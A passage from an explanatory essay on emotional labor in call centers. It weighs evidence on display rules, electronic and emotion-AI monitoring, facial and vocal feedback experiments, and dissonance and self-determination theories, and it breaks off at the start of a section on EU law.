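The nurses' survey complicates the case for abolishing rules about emotional displays. Nurses who reported stronger requirements to express emotion had less burnout, with a correlation of −0.34. Clear expectations may help, or contented nurses may notice the same rules but mind them less. *The Complexity of Deep Acting* (2025), a survey of 854 workers in Ontario, found that surface acting was associated with worse mental health whether the job required people to show positive emotions or hide negative ones. If surface acting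 itself causes the harm, abolishing a rule will help only those workers who then stop acting.

Many workers might keep surface acting even if their employers dropped their display rules. A waiter who depends on tips would still have a reason to smile, and customers can punish workers without a manager's help. The New Statesman (2019) noted that Uber drivers can lose their jobs if their ratings from passengers fall too low. A company could therefore use ratings to enforce cheerfulness without having any display rules.

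Workers also object to some display rules more than others. *Display Rules and Strain in Service Jobs* (Grandey and Fisk, 2004) found, in surveys and experiments, that people who thought their employer's control over their displays was unfair were more exhausted and more likely to want to quit. Participants thought the control was fairer when they expected the displays to bring them money or good relationships, and less fair when the rules made them feel controlled. A bonus for sounding warm could make the rules seem fairer by offering money, but also less fair by making workers feel controlled.

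Ten years after the original proposal, emlyon business school, in its account of the research on loss spirals, recommends milder changes: employers should ask whether they need their display rules, allow more authentic expression, let workers push back against hostile customers and give workers enough breaks. A call center could test much of this cheaply by letting a random half of its teams drop the warmth and end the call when a customer becomes abusive. After six months, it could compare their exhaustion, resignations and customer ratings with the other teams'.

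## What monitoring adds to the strain

A trial like that would show how much a display rule strains agents, but not how much scoring does. An agent who has to sound warm, and whose employer scores every call for warmth, might be exhausted because of the rule, because of the scoring, or because scoring makes the rule harder to ignore. Researchers would need four groups of agents to separate these explanations. The exhaustion scores in this table are invented.

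| | Nobody scores the calls | Software scores every call |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may sound as they like | 10 | 12 |
| Agents must sound warm | 15 | 20 |

The rule alone adds 5 points and scoring alone adds 2, so agents with both would score 17 if the effects simply added up. They score 20. If R is 1 for agents who have the rule and 0 for the rest, and S is 1 for agents whose calls the software scores and 0 for the rest, the whole table follows from:

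exhaustion = 10 + 5R + 2S + 3RS

The last term is the extra strain of having both a display rule and monitoring. It could arise because an agent can relax her voice on some calls when a supervisor samples only a few, but not when software scores every call. Adding the software raises exhaustion by 5 points in jobs that already have a display rule and by 2 points in jobs that don't, so an employer with a display rule would underestimate the effect if it relied on a study of jobs without one.

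### Display rules in a simulated call center

Goldberg and Grandey (2007), in *Display rules versus display autonomy*, tested the effect of a display rule in a simulated call center, where participants took orders from three "customers." The researchers randomly assigned some participants to be enthusiastic and hide frustration, and let the others express what they liked. Those with the rule reported more exhaustion afterwards and made more errors on the order form.

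Unlike the surveys of surface acting, the experiment assigned the rule at random, so the two groups should have had similar personalities, similar customers and the same sense of being observed by researchers. The result is good evidence that a display rule can cause exhaustion by itself, at least for an hour or so. It can't show whether following one for years leads to burnout.

Surface acting accounted for the rule's effect on exhaustion, while deep acting did not. This part of the evidence is weaker because participants chose how to comply. Surface acting did not account for the errors, which the rule seems to have increased directly. Perhaps remembering to sound enthusiastic takes attention that people need to fill in a form. If so, an employer that grades agents on both warmth and accuracy may be penalizing some of them for errors its own rule caused.

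Goldberg and Grandey also tested the effect of a hostile customer. Hostility made participants more exhausted overall and led to more errors during the hostile call. The researchers expected the display rule to make hostility harder to bear but did not find this, though an experiment needs many more participants to detect such a combined effect than to detect the effect of either factor alone. Still, the finding suggests that abusive callers and display rules each cause some exhaustion.

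### How much stress monitoring causes

There is much more research on electronic performance monitoring, but most of it concerns work in general, not emotional displays. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples. In the 34 that measured stress, which covered about 8,200 people, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.11. If both follow a bell curve, about 54% of workers with above-median monitoring would also have above-median stress, compared with 46% of other workers. The equivalent figures for surface acting and exhaustion were 65% and 35%.

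The stronger correlation for acting doesn't show that monitoring matters far less. Workers usually report both their acting and their exhaustion, which inflates that correlation, while in many monitoring studies the researchers set up the monitoring themselves. The correlation between monitoring and stress also varies widely around its average of 0.11. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation has a standard deviation of 0.18 across studies. If those correlations follow a bell curve too, monitoring goes along with less stress in about a quarter of settings and with considerably more in others.

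Field studies found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress, and laboratory studies found none. This may be because laboratory sessions are short and nobody's job is at stake. In one session, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Field studies mostly compare groups or correlate survey answers, so some of their correlation may arise because employers monitor stressful jobs more closely.

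Display rules might also contribute to the difference. People handling wooden pegs don't have to sound warm, but field research on monitoring has concentrated on call centers, where agents usually do. Field studies may therefore be measuring the extra strain of combining a display rule with monitoring. This is speculative, because Siegel and colleagues did not compare jobs with and without display rules, and half of their studies date from 2009 or earlier.

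The same meta-analysis found no relationship between monitoring and performance (−0.01), and found that monitored workers engaged in slightly more counterproductive behavior, such as deliberately working slowly (0.09). So employers can't assume that the added stress comes with better work.

Newer surveys are larger but measure monitoring only by whether workers feel watched. ADP Research's *People at Work 2025* (2025) covered nearly 38,000 workers in 34 markets. Almost a third said their employer constantly watched them, and they reported more stress and lower productivity. In a 2024 study of more than 3,500 Canadian workers, described in Scientific American, those who perceived surveillance reported more pressure and stress, and less autonomy and privacy. In both surveys, stress may have made workers more alert to being watched, and managers may have watched workers more closely if they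 were already struggling.

Monitoring may also strain workers in a way that faking emotions does not, by making them doubt their abilities. Jeske and Santuzzi, in *Monitoring what and how*, surveyed 190 student workers. Those who were closely monitored, by camera or through recordings of their chats, phone calls and data entry, tended to be less satisfied with their jobs, less committed to their employer and less confident in their own abilities. In the survey of 1,552 employees, surface acting had almost no correlation with such confidence. The two samples are too different for a firm comparison, but a worker could plausibly fake cheerfulness all day and still feel competent, yet start to doubt herself when her employer checks everything she does.

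### Emotional privacy

Unlike keystroke counting, emotion AI is also meant to detect what a worker feels. Roemmich and colleagues introduced the term "emotional privacy" for privacy over one's emotions, and argue that people should have a right to it. They draw on one theory in which people own their private information and set rules for those they share it with, and another in which privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting.

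The insulted agent loses no privacy if she tells a friend at lunch that the caller made her furious, because she chose whom to tell and friends talk about such things at lunch. If software infers the same fury from her voice and reports it to her supervisor, that violates her privacy under both theories, and she has reason to object even if the supervisor does nothing with the information. A different problem arises if the software is wrong and she was only tired, because her supervisor now believes something false about her feelings.

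Roemmich and colleagues based their account on interviews of about 90 minutes with 15 American workers. Six knew that their employers had used emotion AI on them. The other nine imagined it, starting from monitoring they already knew about. For example, an interviewer might ask someone whose workplace had security cameras to imagine that the cameras could detect moods. Some of the nine may have been subject to emotion AI without knowing it, because an employer can feed existing recordings into emotion software without telling anyone. To avoid leading people, interviewers did not use the words "AI" or "surveillance" unless the worker did first.

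Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023), in *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, analyzed written answers from 395 American adults about the benefits and risks they would expect if emotion AI were used on them at work. About 32% saw no benefit to themselves, even though they had just read scenarios in which the technology could help workers. Others mentioned better wellbeing or less biased decisions, but worried that employers would use the results against them.

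Some participants expected to cope by showing the emotions the employer wanted, which is how scoring could make a display rule more tiring. Others expected to refuse, even if that meant quitting. But people's expectations are a poor guide to what they would do, especially when refusing means giving up a wage. Corvite and colleagues also deliberately oversampled people of color, gender minorities and people with experience of mental illness. This helps reveal risks that most workers don't face, but the 32% is not an estimate for American workers as a whole.

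People who have experienced emotion AI at work can be more positive about it. Piispanen and Rousi (2024), in *Emotion AI in Workplace Environments*, interviewed 11 people at a Finnish research institute that used it. They tended to favor monitoring of wellbeing when they saw the benefits for themselves. They still had concerns, even though they knew how the technology worked and who was collecting the data. The researchers say clear policies and open communication could ease these concerns.

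The Finnish result shows that workers don't always hate emotion AI, but the institute is very different from a call center that docks an agent's bonus for sounding flat. Reading a worker's mood to help her feel better threatens her privacy but doesn't necessarily impose a display rule. Of the 421 people in these three studies, only 17 are known to have described emotion AI that their own employers used. None of the studies measured whether exhaustion rose after an employer introduced emotion AI.

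### Call-center workers under real monitoring

For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 22 call-center workers in Britain and 12 in Greece, in 2022 and early 2023, about the monitoring they worked under. The study was about the use of data and algorithms to manage work, not emotion AI, but workers in Greece listed tone of voice among the things their employer monitored. It is unclear whether software or supervisors judged it.

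One of them, whom the researchers call Eva, said that supervisors would tell workers they hadn't been "very empathic" and should lower their voices and speak faster. These demands are hard to combine, since a caller who wants sympathy may not want to be rushed. Because workers' bonuses depended on their statistics and two evaluations a week, supervisors were in effect enforcing a display rule.

Most complaints were about time. A worker at the British telecom company BT said that advisers might start with 10 or 11 targets and end up with as many as 16. Another worker said the system marked him down for not keeping to his schedule if a call overran by a few minutes, though he couldn't hang up on the customer. An older adviser at BT tended to listen to customers before starting on the work, which made his calls longer. He missed his targets, and managers eventually pushed him out. Monitoring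 speed can therefore add to emotional labor even when nobody scores emotion, because an agent has to sound patient while worrying about time.

Monitoring can also deprive workers of each other's support. Managers in Greece ranked workers in league tables, and one worker said this made them competitive and left no feeling of being a team. Another barely knew his colleagues because they communicated through apps. An agent who can't complain to anyone after a caller insults her may take longer to get over it.

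Not everyone was distressed, and some long-serving staff said they had learned to pay little attention to the numbers. Dencik and colleagues found many interviewees through unions and personal contacts, so dissatisfied workers may be overrepresented. The accounts show how monitoring causes strain, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### When AI makes the callers angrier

AI can also exhaust agents without monitoring them. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2026), an article in the news outlet Labor Today, reports on a survey of 168 call-center workers that a South Korean union federation's research institute conducted between September and November 2025. Respondents said that customer complaints had risen 18%, from an average of 8.55 a day to 10.08, after their employers introduced AI systems. Also, 63.1% had received complaints about the AI itself, most often from irritated or angry customers.

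The institute also surveyed 706 people who had used AI systems at call centers and found that 18% were satisfied and 54.2% were dissatisfied. Many customers probably reach a human agent only after the AI has failed to help them, so agents would face angrier callers even if display rules and monitoring stayed the same. Goldberg and Grandey's experiment suggests that such callers would tire agents whatever the display rules. An employer that introduces a customer chatbot and emotion scoring at the same time could easily blame one for strain that the other caused.

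Workers also reported more work between calls, and 60.8% said that conditions had worsened. Only 1.5% reported any consultation before AI was introduced. Workers who answer a union's survey may be unusually unhappy, however, and few people can remember precisely how many complaints they used to get. Most of the percentages are consistent with a group of 130 respondents whose workplaces had introduced AI, in which case 1.5% would be two people.

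### Which features of monitoring matter

How an employer uses the information seems to make a large difference. The psychologists David Holman, Claire Chissick and Peter Totterdell studied call centers in 2002 and found less depression, anxiety and emotional exhaustion where employers used monitoring to develop workers' skills rather than to discipline them. They also argued that more intense monitoring makes jobs less satisfying because it increases the pressure on workers.

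In *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, O'Brady and Doellgast (2021) used a 2017 survey of 1,894 unionized workers at American telecom call centers to examine purpose and fairness. Workers rated how helpful their union was in matters such as fair monitoring and protection from discipline. They also answered questions about whether performance metrics were reasonable and whether their employer used monitoring to help develop their skills. The average answer to the last question was 1.96 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

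Workers who found their union more helpful were less exhausted. O'Brady and Doellgast estimated how much of this link runs through monitoring by multiplying the coefficients along each path:

- More helpful union, more use of monitoring for development, less exhaustion: 0.255 × (−0.147) ≈ −0.037
- More helpful union, fairer metrics, less exhaustion: 0.119 × (−0.289) ≈ −0.034
- More helpful union, more use for development, fairer metrics, less exhaustion: 0.255 × 0.271 × (−0.289) ≈ −0.020

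Together these come to about −0.09, and a direct link of −0.12 brings the total to −0.21. A worker whose rating of the union is one standard deviation higher therefore has an exhaustion score about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, and monitoring accounts for a little under half of that difference. Fair metrics have the largest direct link to exhaustion in the model, at −0.289.

These numbers are associations measured at one moment. Exhaustion may lead a worker to call her metrics unreasonable and her union useless. Only 5.4% of the workers in these call centers took part. All the respondents had a union, so the survey doesn't show the effect of having one. But the link between purpose and fairness has some independent support. O'Brady and Doellgast cite a study of training in which participants thought feedback was fairer when researchers told them the tracking was for their development.

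Grandey and Fisk also report in their survey that people with more power at work think display requirements are fairer. An executive who approves a scoring system may therefore underestimate how unfair it seems to the agents. Consistent with this, agents seemed to mind sentiment analysis less in the British call centers where they found it easier to challenge a score.

Workers also care whether they can tell when someone is listening. In O'Brady and Doellgast's focus groups, one group said they preferred supervisors to plug in to the phone at their desk, because then they knew someone was listening. Remote listening was more stressful, since any call might be the one that counted. Software that scores every call removes this uncertainty, but only because every call then counts. Some supervisors also sent instant messages during calls, which distracted workers from the customer.

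Feedback from the monitoring system may add to workers' stress. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between monitoring and stress in studies where the system gave workers feedback, and −0.02 where it did not. The comparison was exploratory, and the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the benefits of using monitoring for development, because a trainer who explains how to handle a difficult call offers more help than an alert that reads "speaking quickly." Performance targets were associated with lower job satisfaction, but their effect on stress was unclear. Siegel and colleagues found too few studies to test whether using monitoring for development reduces stress.

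Better-designed monitoring may improve workers' attitudes more than it reduces their stress. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that organizations that monitored more transparently and less invasively could expect more positive attitudes. But according to Scientific American, the meta-analysis also found that monitoring of any type, subtle or obvious, tended to increase stress. If an employer explains its scoring system carefully, agents might resent it less but still feel tense on every call.

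Much also depends on the supervisor. *Display Rule "Regulators"* (2005), a study of 940 call-center employees, found that employees' exhaustion varied by supervisor, even among people doing the same job. At BT, one interviewee said that managers decided which statistics to monitor and sometimes changed their minds, and another thought the whole experience came down to management style. A lenient manager could ignore a break that ran a minute over, while a hostile one could search the data for a reason to get rid of someone. If software converts scores directly into pay, a hostile manager loses some of that power, but a lenient one can no longer overlook an agent's flat voice after a caller has insulted her.

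## Whether enforcement changes the feeling or only the display

An agent who can't count on a lenient manager has to sound warm on every call. After six months, she may be just as angry at callers who insult her but better at hiding it. Or she may feel less anger during the calls, or feel as much as before but believe she feels less, perhaps because software keeps grading her as calm. She may also have formed a lasting habit of feeling sympathy without effort, even in a later job where nobody scores her voice.

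Researchers have trouble telling a change in feeling from a change in belief, because they mostly measure feelings by asking people about them. If the agent ticks "not angry," either change could be the reason. Bodily signs help a little, but sweaty palms can accompany fear, anger or excitement. To learn about habits, researchers would have to follow people for months and then see what happens when the pressure stops. Most relevant experiments are short, so they provide much better evidence about momentary feelings than about habits.

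### Smiling and feeling happy

The psychologist William James argued in 1890 that people feel sorry because they cry, and not the other way around. A modern version of his idea, the facial feedback hypothesis, is that facial expressions influence feelings. If the influence were strong, surface acting would partly turn into real feeling. An agent who had to smile would become more cheerful, and her emotional dissonance would shrink.

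In the most famous test, from 1988, Fritz Strack and two colleagues had people rate cartoons while holding a pen in their mouths. Holding it between the teeth produces something like a smile, while using the lips prevents one. The smiling group rated the cartoons 0.82 points funnier on a ten-point scale, apparently without realizing that they were smiling. In 2016, 17 teams repeated the experiment and found an average difference of only 0.03 points.

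Some defenders of the original result argued that the 2016 teams failed to reproduce it because they had openly filmed their participants. They suggested that people who know they are on camera focus on themselves in a way that interferes with what they feel. If so, smiling for an employer's camera would improve workers' moods less than smiling unobserved. But a later review of 137 studies found that expressions had a small average effect on feelings whether or not the researchers had filmed participants.

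Supporters of the hypothesis, critics and undecided researchers then designed a new test together. *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022) recruited 3,878 people in 19 countries. Participants thought the study was about how movement affects mental arithmetic. They smiled for five seconds in one of three ways, held a neutral pose for another five, and rated their happiness from 1 to 7 after each. The main analysis included only the 1,504 people who showed no sign of guessing the purpose, passed the attention checks and followed the instructions.

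| How participants smiled | Rise in happiness over the neutral pose | How genuine the smile felt (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying photographs of smiling actors | 0.49 | 4.15 |
| Raising their cheeks and the corners of their lips on instruction | 0.40 | 3.91 |
| Holding a pen between their teeth | 0.04 | 2.98 |

The genuineness ratings cover all 3,878 people. Copying a smile raised happiness by about 8% of the scale's range. This effect is small, but looking at pleasant photographs raised happiness by only 0.30 points. Part of the effect may come from the dullness of keeping a blank face. Among people who saw no pleasant photographs, those who copied a smile were still 0.48 points happier than after a filler task such as tapping a leg, while those who raised their cheeks on instruction were only 0.20 points happier.

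People whose smiles felt more genuine to them also gained more happiness. An agent who is surface acting knows that her smile isn't genuine, so she might gain less than average. But a smile probably also feels more genuine to someone who is already cheering up.

Smiling did not make people less angry or anxious. Their anger and anxiety ratings fell by 0.02 and 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Nobody had insulted these participants, so they may not have been very angry to begin with. Still, the result gives an employer no reason to expect that compulsory smiling will calm an insulted agent, though at best it might make her slightly happier.

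Many of the researchers also doubt that smiling exercises could do much for wellbeing. Pleasant photographs have a similar effect and have not become a serious treatment for unhappiness.

### Hearing a happier voice

Agents on the phone hear themselves all day, so enforcement might also affect their feelings by changing how they sound to themselves. *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states* (Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether hearing their own voices altered by software changed people's emotions. According to The World's *New research reveals how our own voice influences our moods* (2016), about 100 participants rated their emotions, read a short story aloud while listening to themselves through headphones, and rated their emotions again. They didn't know that the software was making their voices sound happier, sadder or more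 fearful.

The changes were slight. *DAVID* (Rachman, Liuni and colleagues, 2017), which documents the software, lists a rise in pitch of 50 cents (half a semitone) for the happy voice and a fall of 70 cents for the sad one. A speaker with a pitch of 200 hertz would hear about 206 hertz in the happy voice and 192 in the sad one. The software also makes the happy voice brighter and the sad one darker, and speakers hear the altered voice with a delay of less than 20 milliseconds.

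Only 16 people noticed, and the researchers excluded them. Among the rest, those who heard a happier voice reported better moods, and those who heard a sadder voice reported worse ones. Their skin conductance, which reflects sweating, also changed to match the emotion in the voice. This suggests that the software affected more than their questionnaire answers.

Surface acting would cheer up the insulted agent if her own warm voice affected her in the same way, but the participants had not tried to sound happy, and this seems to matter. In *Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed*, Goupil, Johansson and colleagues (2021) made the alterations easier to notice by changing their direction after every four trials. Their 48 participants read aloud 36 short scenarios, such as receiving good or bad news, talked about how each would make them feel, and rated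 that feeling from very negative to very positive.

The 31 people who didn't notice the alterations gave more positive ratings when they heard themselves sounding happy. The average shift was 0.16 of the usual spread in a person's ratings. The standardized effect size (d) was 0.51, which is conventionally considered medium. The sad voice made no clear difference to these ratings, and neither voice made a clear difference for the 17 people who noticed.

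About half of the people who hadn't noticed the alterations still corrected for them, for example by lowering their pitch when the software raised it. The happy voice had no clear effect on their ratings under the alterations they corrected for. So some part of the speech system can apparently treat a voice as not quite one's own before the speaker notices anything odd.

A surface-acting agent resembles the people who noticed because she knows why her voice sounds warm, so she has little reason to treat it as evidence of her mood. That might change if the warmth became so automatic that she stopped noticing it, but a single laboratory session can't show whether this happens. Goupil and colleagues also asked about feelings in imagined situations, so their experiment is better evidence of what people believe than of what they feel at the time.

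Employers could also use voice-altering software directly, for example in call center agents' headsets. Costa, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Regulating Feelings During Interpersonal Conflicts by Changing Voice Self-perception*, proposed it as a way to manage emotions without conscious effort. In one of their two studies, described in Costa's *Interpersonal Conflicts*, people who heard themselves speaking in a calmer tone during relationship conflicts felt less anxious. But if the effect disappears when people notice the alteration, the software may work best on workers whose employers haven't told them about it.

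### Hiding anger and hiding amusement

The insulted agent has to hide her irritation as well as sound warm. In the film experiments that Grandey described, people who hid disgust or sadness felt it just as strongly. An earlier experiment suggests that hiding an emotion can also put the body under strain. In 1993 James Gross and Robert Levenson showed 85 people a disgusting film. Heart rates fell among those who hid their reactions, perhaps because they moved less, but their skin conductance and some other signs of arousal rose.

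In 1997 Gross and Levenson showed sad, neutral and amusing films to 180 women, half of whom hid their reactions. Those women felt less amusement than the others, but no less sadness. Hiding their reactions also increased signs of cardiovascular arousal during the sad and amusing films, but not the neutral one. This suggests that the strain came from holding back an emotion, not just from sitting still.

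These findings probably apply to call centers better than the voice experiments do, because the participants were knowingly hiding real feelings on instruction. They suggest that a rule against showing irritation may leave workers still irritated and more physically aroused, while a rule that discourages laughter may reduce their enjoyment. The agent whom Cogito's software flagged for laughing with a customer might have enjoyed her calls less if she had complied.

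The films lasted only minutes, so the experiments don't show whether years of hiding anger would weaken it. Hochschild's flight attendants who "went into robot" showed less feeling, and some may also have felt less, but her interviews can't establish how many.

### Being told how one feels

A score can also influence what a worker believes about her emotions. In 2018 Victoria Hollis and colleagues gave 64 people feedback from a skin conductance sensor. They told some participants that it measured stress, told others that it measured alertness and engagement, and gave the rest neither description. The descriptions strongly influenced how people judged their own emotions. Many tried to check the feedback against their experience, but some trusted it over their own judgment because they thought the system had information about them that they lacked.

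One possible explanation is that people often know they are worked up without being sure why. In a 1962 experiment that Goupil and colleagues discuss, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected people with adrenaline. Those who didn't know what the injection would do were more likely to react with strong emotion than those who did. Attempts to reproduce the experiment had mixed results, so it supports the explanation only modestly.

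After the caller insults her, the agent's heart may be pounding. If her screen shows a coffee cup, she might decide that she is tired. If it shows a stress warning, she might decide that she isn't coping, when she is simply angry at the caller.

Praise could mislead her too, and more so the better she hides her anger. Suppose she hides it perfectly, and the software rates the call as calm. If she trusts the rating, she may conclude that the insult didn't bother her much, although the software was only measuring her acting. She would then lose the clue that Hochschild thought anger provides.

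Agents have good reasons not to trust such ratings. In tests by El-Tawil and colleagues, the voice model's estimates of how energized people felt were almost unrelated to what the speakers reported. An agent who has lost part of her bonus after an unexplained drop in her score is also likely to be more skeptical than a study volunteer. Software presented as a private wellbeing aid could therefore influence what workers believe more than software that cuts their pay, because workers would have less reason to argue with it.

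### Whether a bonus protects the feeling

The psychologist Leon Festinger's influential theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their attitudes, and often relieve the discomfort by changing the attitude. The theory implies that enforcement should not change workers' feelings, because it gives them an obvious reason to sound warm. Emotional dissonance is a separate, narrower idea.

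In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and then paid some of them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who got $1 later rated the tasks +1.35 on average, on a scale from −5 to +5. Those who got $20 averaged −0.05, much closer to the −0.45 from students who hadn't lied. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was reason enough to tell a small lie, but that students who had lied for $1 lacked that excuse and so persuaded themselves that they had partly meant it.

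An agent who stands to lose £240 a month over her tone is in the same position as the students who were paid $20. She can tell herself that she sounds warm only for the money, and go on thinking that the caller is a jerk. A friendly campaign that invites staff to show how much they care would be more likely to change how they feel about callers. If the theory is right, an employer who wants sincere warmth should enforce it lightly. Workers who don't want their feelings changed should prefer an explicit bonus.

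Researchers later shifted from varying the payment to varying whether people felt free to refuse. That version failed a large test in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 4,898 people at 39 laboratories. The study was based on a 1983 experiment that had found a very large effect (d = 2.40) with only ten people in each group.

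About three-quarters of the participants were assigned to write arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees. Experimenters told some to begin and reminded others that whether to write was completely up to them. A third group could also refuse, but its members suggested other policies for the university to look into.

| Group | Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | Support for the unpopular policy afterward (1 to 9) | Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) |
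|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, instructed | 4.44 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | 1.89 |

Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference to people's attitudes (d = −0.03), but arguing for the policy had a small effect. People who freely argued for it ended up more favorable than those who wrote about something else (d = 0.26), although most people who argued for the policy still opposed it. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 57% chance that a random person who freely argued for the policy would be more favorable than a random person who wrote about something else, compared with 50% if the essay had no effect.

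This is evidence against the idea that pressure protects attitudes. The people instructed by the experimenter had an excuse for what they wrote, but their attitudes shifted anyway. However, Vaidis and colleagues didn't vary how much people earned, and an instruction from a researcher is much milder than a threat to someone's pay. Even the instructed group rated their freedom to decline near the middle of the scale. A large bonus might still protect an agent's feelings, even if an instruction does not.

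The experiment also raises doubts about why attitudes changed. Arguing for the policy made people feel more conflicted, as dissonance theory implies. But among participants who were free to refuse, those who felt most conflicted later supported the policy least, which is odd if people change their attitudes to relieve the conflict. Vaidis and colleagues think dissonance may still be involved, but acknowledge that participants may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments.

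If self-persuasion is the explanation, what an employer makes workers do may matter more than how hard it pushes them. An agent can read a compulsory apology from a script without thinking of any reason to sympathize with the caller. She does come up with reasons when she imagines what might have gone wrong in his life, as Delta's instructor recommended. Enforcement would then change her attitude toward callers mainly when it led her to deep act.

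### When workers make the rule their own

An attitude measured minutes after someone writes an essay is very different from a habit. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, more directly addresses whether people keep following a rule when nobody enforces it. It distinguishes several reasons for compliance. Three agents could get the same score for warmth even if one is warm only to get her bonus, another because she would feel guilty if she weren't, and a third because she thinks callers deserve it.

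In 1994 Deci and colleagues asked students to do a boring task, pressing a key whenever a light appeared on a screen. Each student received up to three kinds of support: a reason for the task, an acknowledgment that it might be dull, and wording that presented it as a choice instead of an order. Students who received more support were more likely to continue when they no longer had to. Among those who received at least two kinds, the students who continued longest also tended to enjoy the task more and find it more useful. Among those who received one or none, the relationship was reversed, as if they were continuing out of obligation.

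An agent whose pay falls for reasons even her manager can't explain receives none of this support. Her employer could instead explain why anxious callers need patience, admit that some callers are insufferable, and let her choose her own words. The theory suggests she would then be more likely to adopt the display rule as her own. It also suggests an unexplained score would either produce warmth that stops when the scoring stops or leave her feeling guilty about a rule she doesn't believe in.

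Festinger and Carlsmith's dissonance theory implies that a strong outside reason leaves a person's attitude roughly where it was. In Deci and Ryan's account, pressure can also make people resent a task or feel worse about themselves. The essay experiment can't show which account is right, because it didn't test whether anyone kept arguing for higher fees afterward.

A call center could test whether enforcement changes agents' feelings or only their display by suspending the warmth bonus for a random half of its teams, telling them so, and continuing to record calls. If their warmth dropped within days, they had probably only been complying. If it lasted for months, some agents must have either adopted the rule or got used to following it. A confidential survey might show whether they believed in the rule or felt guilty when they broke it.

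Displays can also persist because people can't switch them off. One flight attendant told Hochschild that after a long trip she was exhausted but couldn't relax. She kept giggling, chattering and calling friends, and felt unable to escape the artificial elation that had kept her going on the plane. Her feelings had changed, at least for the evening, in a way neither she nor Delta would have chosen.

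### What workers feel on the job

Studies of people at work involve real customers and last longer than laboratory experiments. For *Emotion Regulation in Customer Service Roles*, Totterdell and Holman (2003) gave pocket computers to 18 call-center employees. Every two hours at work for two weeks, the employees recorded what had happened, how they were regulating their emotions, and which emotions they had felt and expressed. They completed 537 reports, about 30 each.

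Researchers can see the gap between felt and expressed emotion by asking about each separately, but not by scoring the agent's voice. Surface and deep acting had different consequences for the employees, and the results supported much of the emotion-regulation model of emotional labor. Totterdell and Holman add that the model must cover only emotion regulation that serves the organization's goals. An agent who thinks about her vacation to get through a dull afternoon is also regulating her emotions, but not to satisfy a display rule.

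In a 2011 diary study of bus drivers, Brent Scott and Christopher Barnes found that drivers were in worse moods and withdrew more from their work on days when they did more surface acting. Their moods were better on days when they did more deep acting. These relationships were stronger among women.

Drivers did not feel better on days when they faked more smiles, which suggests that smiling does not make people much happier. The study doesn't rule out a small improvement in mood of the kind that Coles and colleagues found, because drivers may also fake more on days with worse passengers. Any such improvement was too small to outweigh the rest of the day. The deep-acting result is more encouraging, though drivers who start the day in a good mood may also find it easier to sympathize with passengers.

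Neither study tested enforcement. The call-center employees and bus drivers chose how to handle each customer, and the researchers didn't change the display rules or the penalties for breaking them. The results suggest how workers might feel if scoring led them to use one kind of acting more, but not which kind that would be.

### From five seconds to six months

A small lift in mood could matter if it accumulated. Suppose that smiling at work makes an agent b points happier each day, and that a fraction r of any lift remains the next day. After many days, the total lift would settle at:

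b / (1 − r)

With b = 0.4, roughly what Coles and colleagues found for a voluntary smile, the result depends heavily on r.

| Share of the lift that remains the next day (r) | Eventual lift on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 4 |

The value of r for a compulsory smile is unknown, because participants in the facial feedback experiment rated their happiness only right after holding the pose. It is probably close to zero, since a value near 0.9 would make experienced flight attendants exceptionally happy. The lift might also shrink as the agent gets used to smiling.

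To find out whether scoring changes what workers feel, researchers would need reports from the same workers before and after it began. The best-known workplace studies of emotion AI were not designed to make this comparison. Sun's office dataset has no self-reports, and in the interview studies, researchers asked workers what they thought of the technology, not how their feelings changed after it arrived.

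Totterdell and Holman's method would suit such a study. Agents could report their felt and expressed emotions every two hours for two weeks before scoring began, then do the same soon after it began and six months later. If their displays became warmer but their feelings didn't, enforcement would have produced surface acting. If both became warmer, the agents could be deep acting or could have come to believe the software's ratings. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could hide the ratings from some agents while still paying them according to their scores.

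The study would also need teams without scoring for comparison. In the essay experiment, people who freely argued for the unpopular policy became 1.00 point more favorable to it than they had been weeks earlier, but those who wrote about other policies also became 0.47 points more favorable to it. Without the second group, a researcher would have attributed about twice as much change to the essay as it seems to have caused.

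Eighteen agents would probably be too few. A common rule of thumb for a simple comparison of two equal groups is that each needs about 16/d² people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. If scoring changed feelings as much as the essay changed attitudes (d = 0.26), each group would need about 240 agents. Repeated reports from each agent could reduce that number, while similarities among agents on the same team would increase it.

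The researchers would have to keep individual answers from the employer, because an agent whose bonus depends on sounding warm has good reason to say she feels warm if her manager will see her answer.

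## What the law allows

Employers in the European Union generally can't use software to infer agents' feelings from their voices. Employers in Britain and the United States face no such ban, though they have to follow privacy and discrimination laws. The EU ban has gaps that allow much of the scoring call centers already do.

### The European ban

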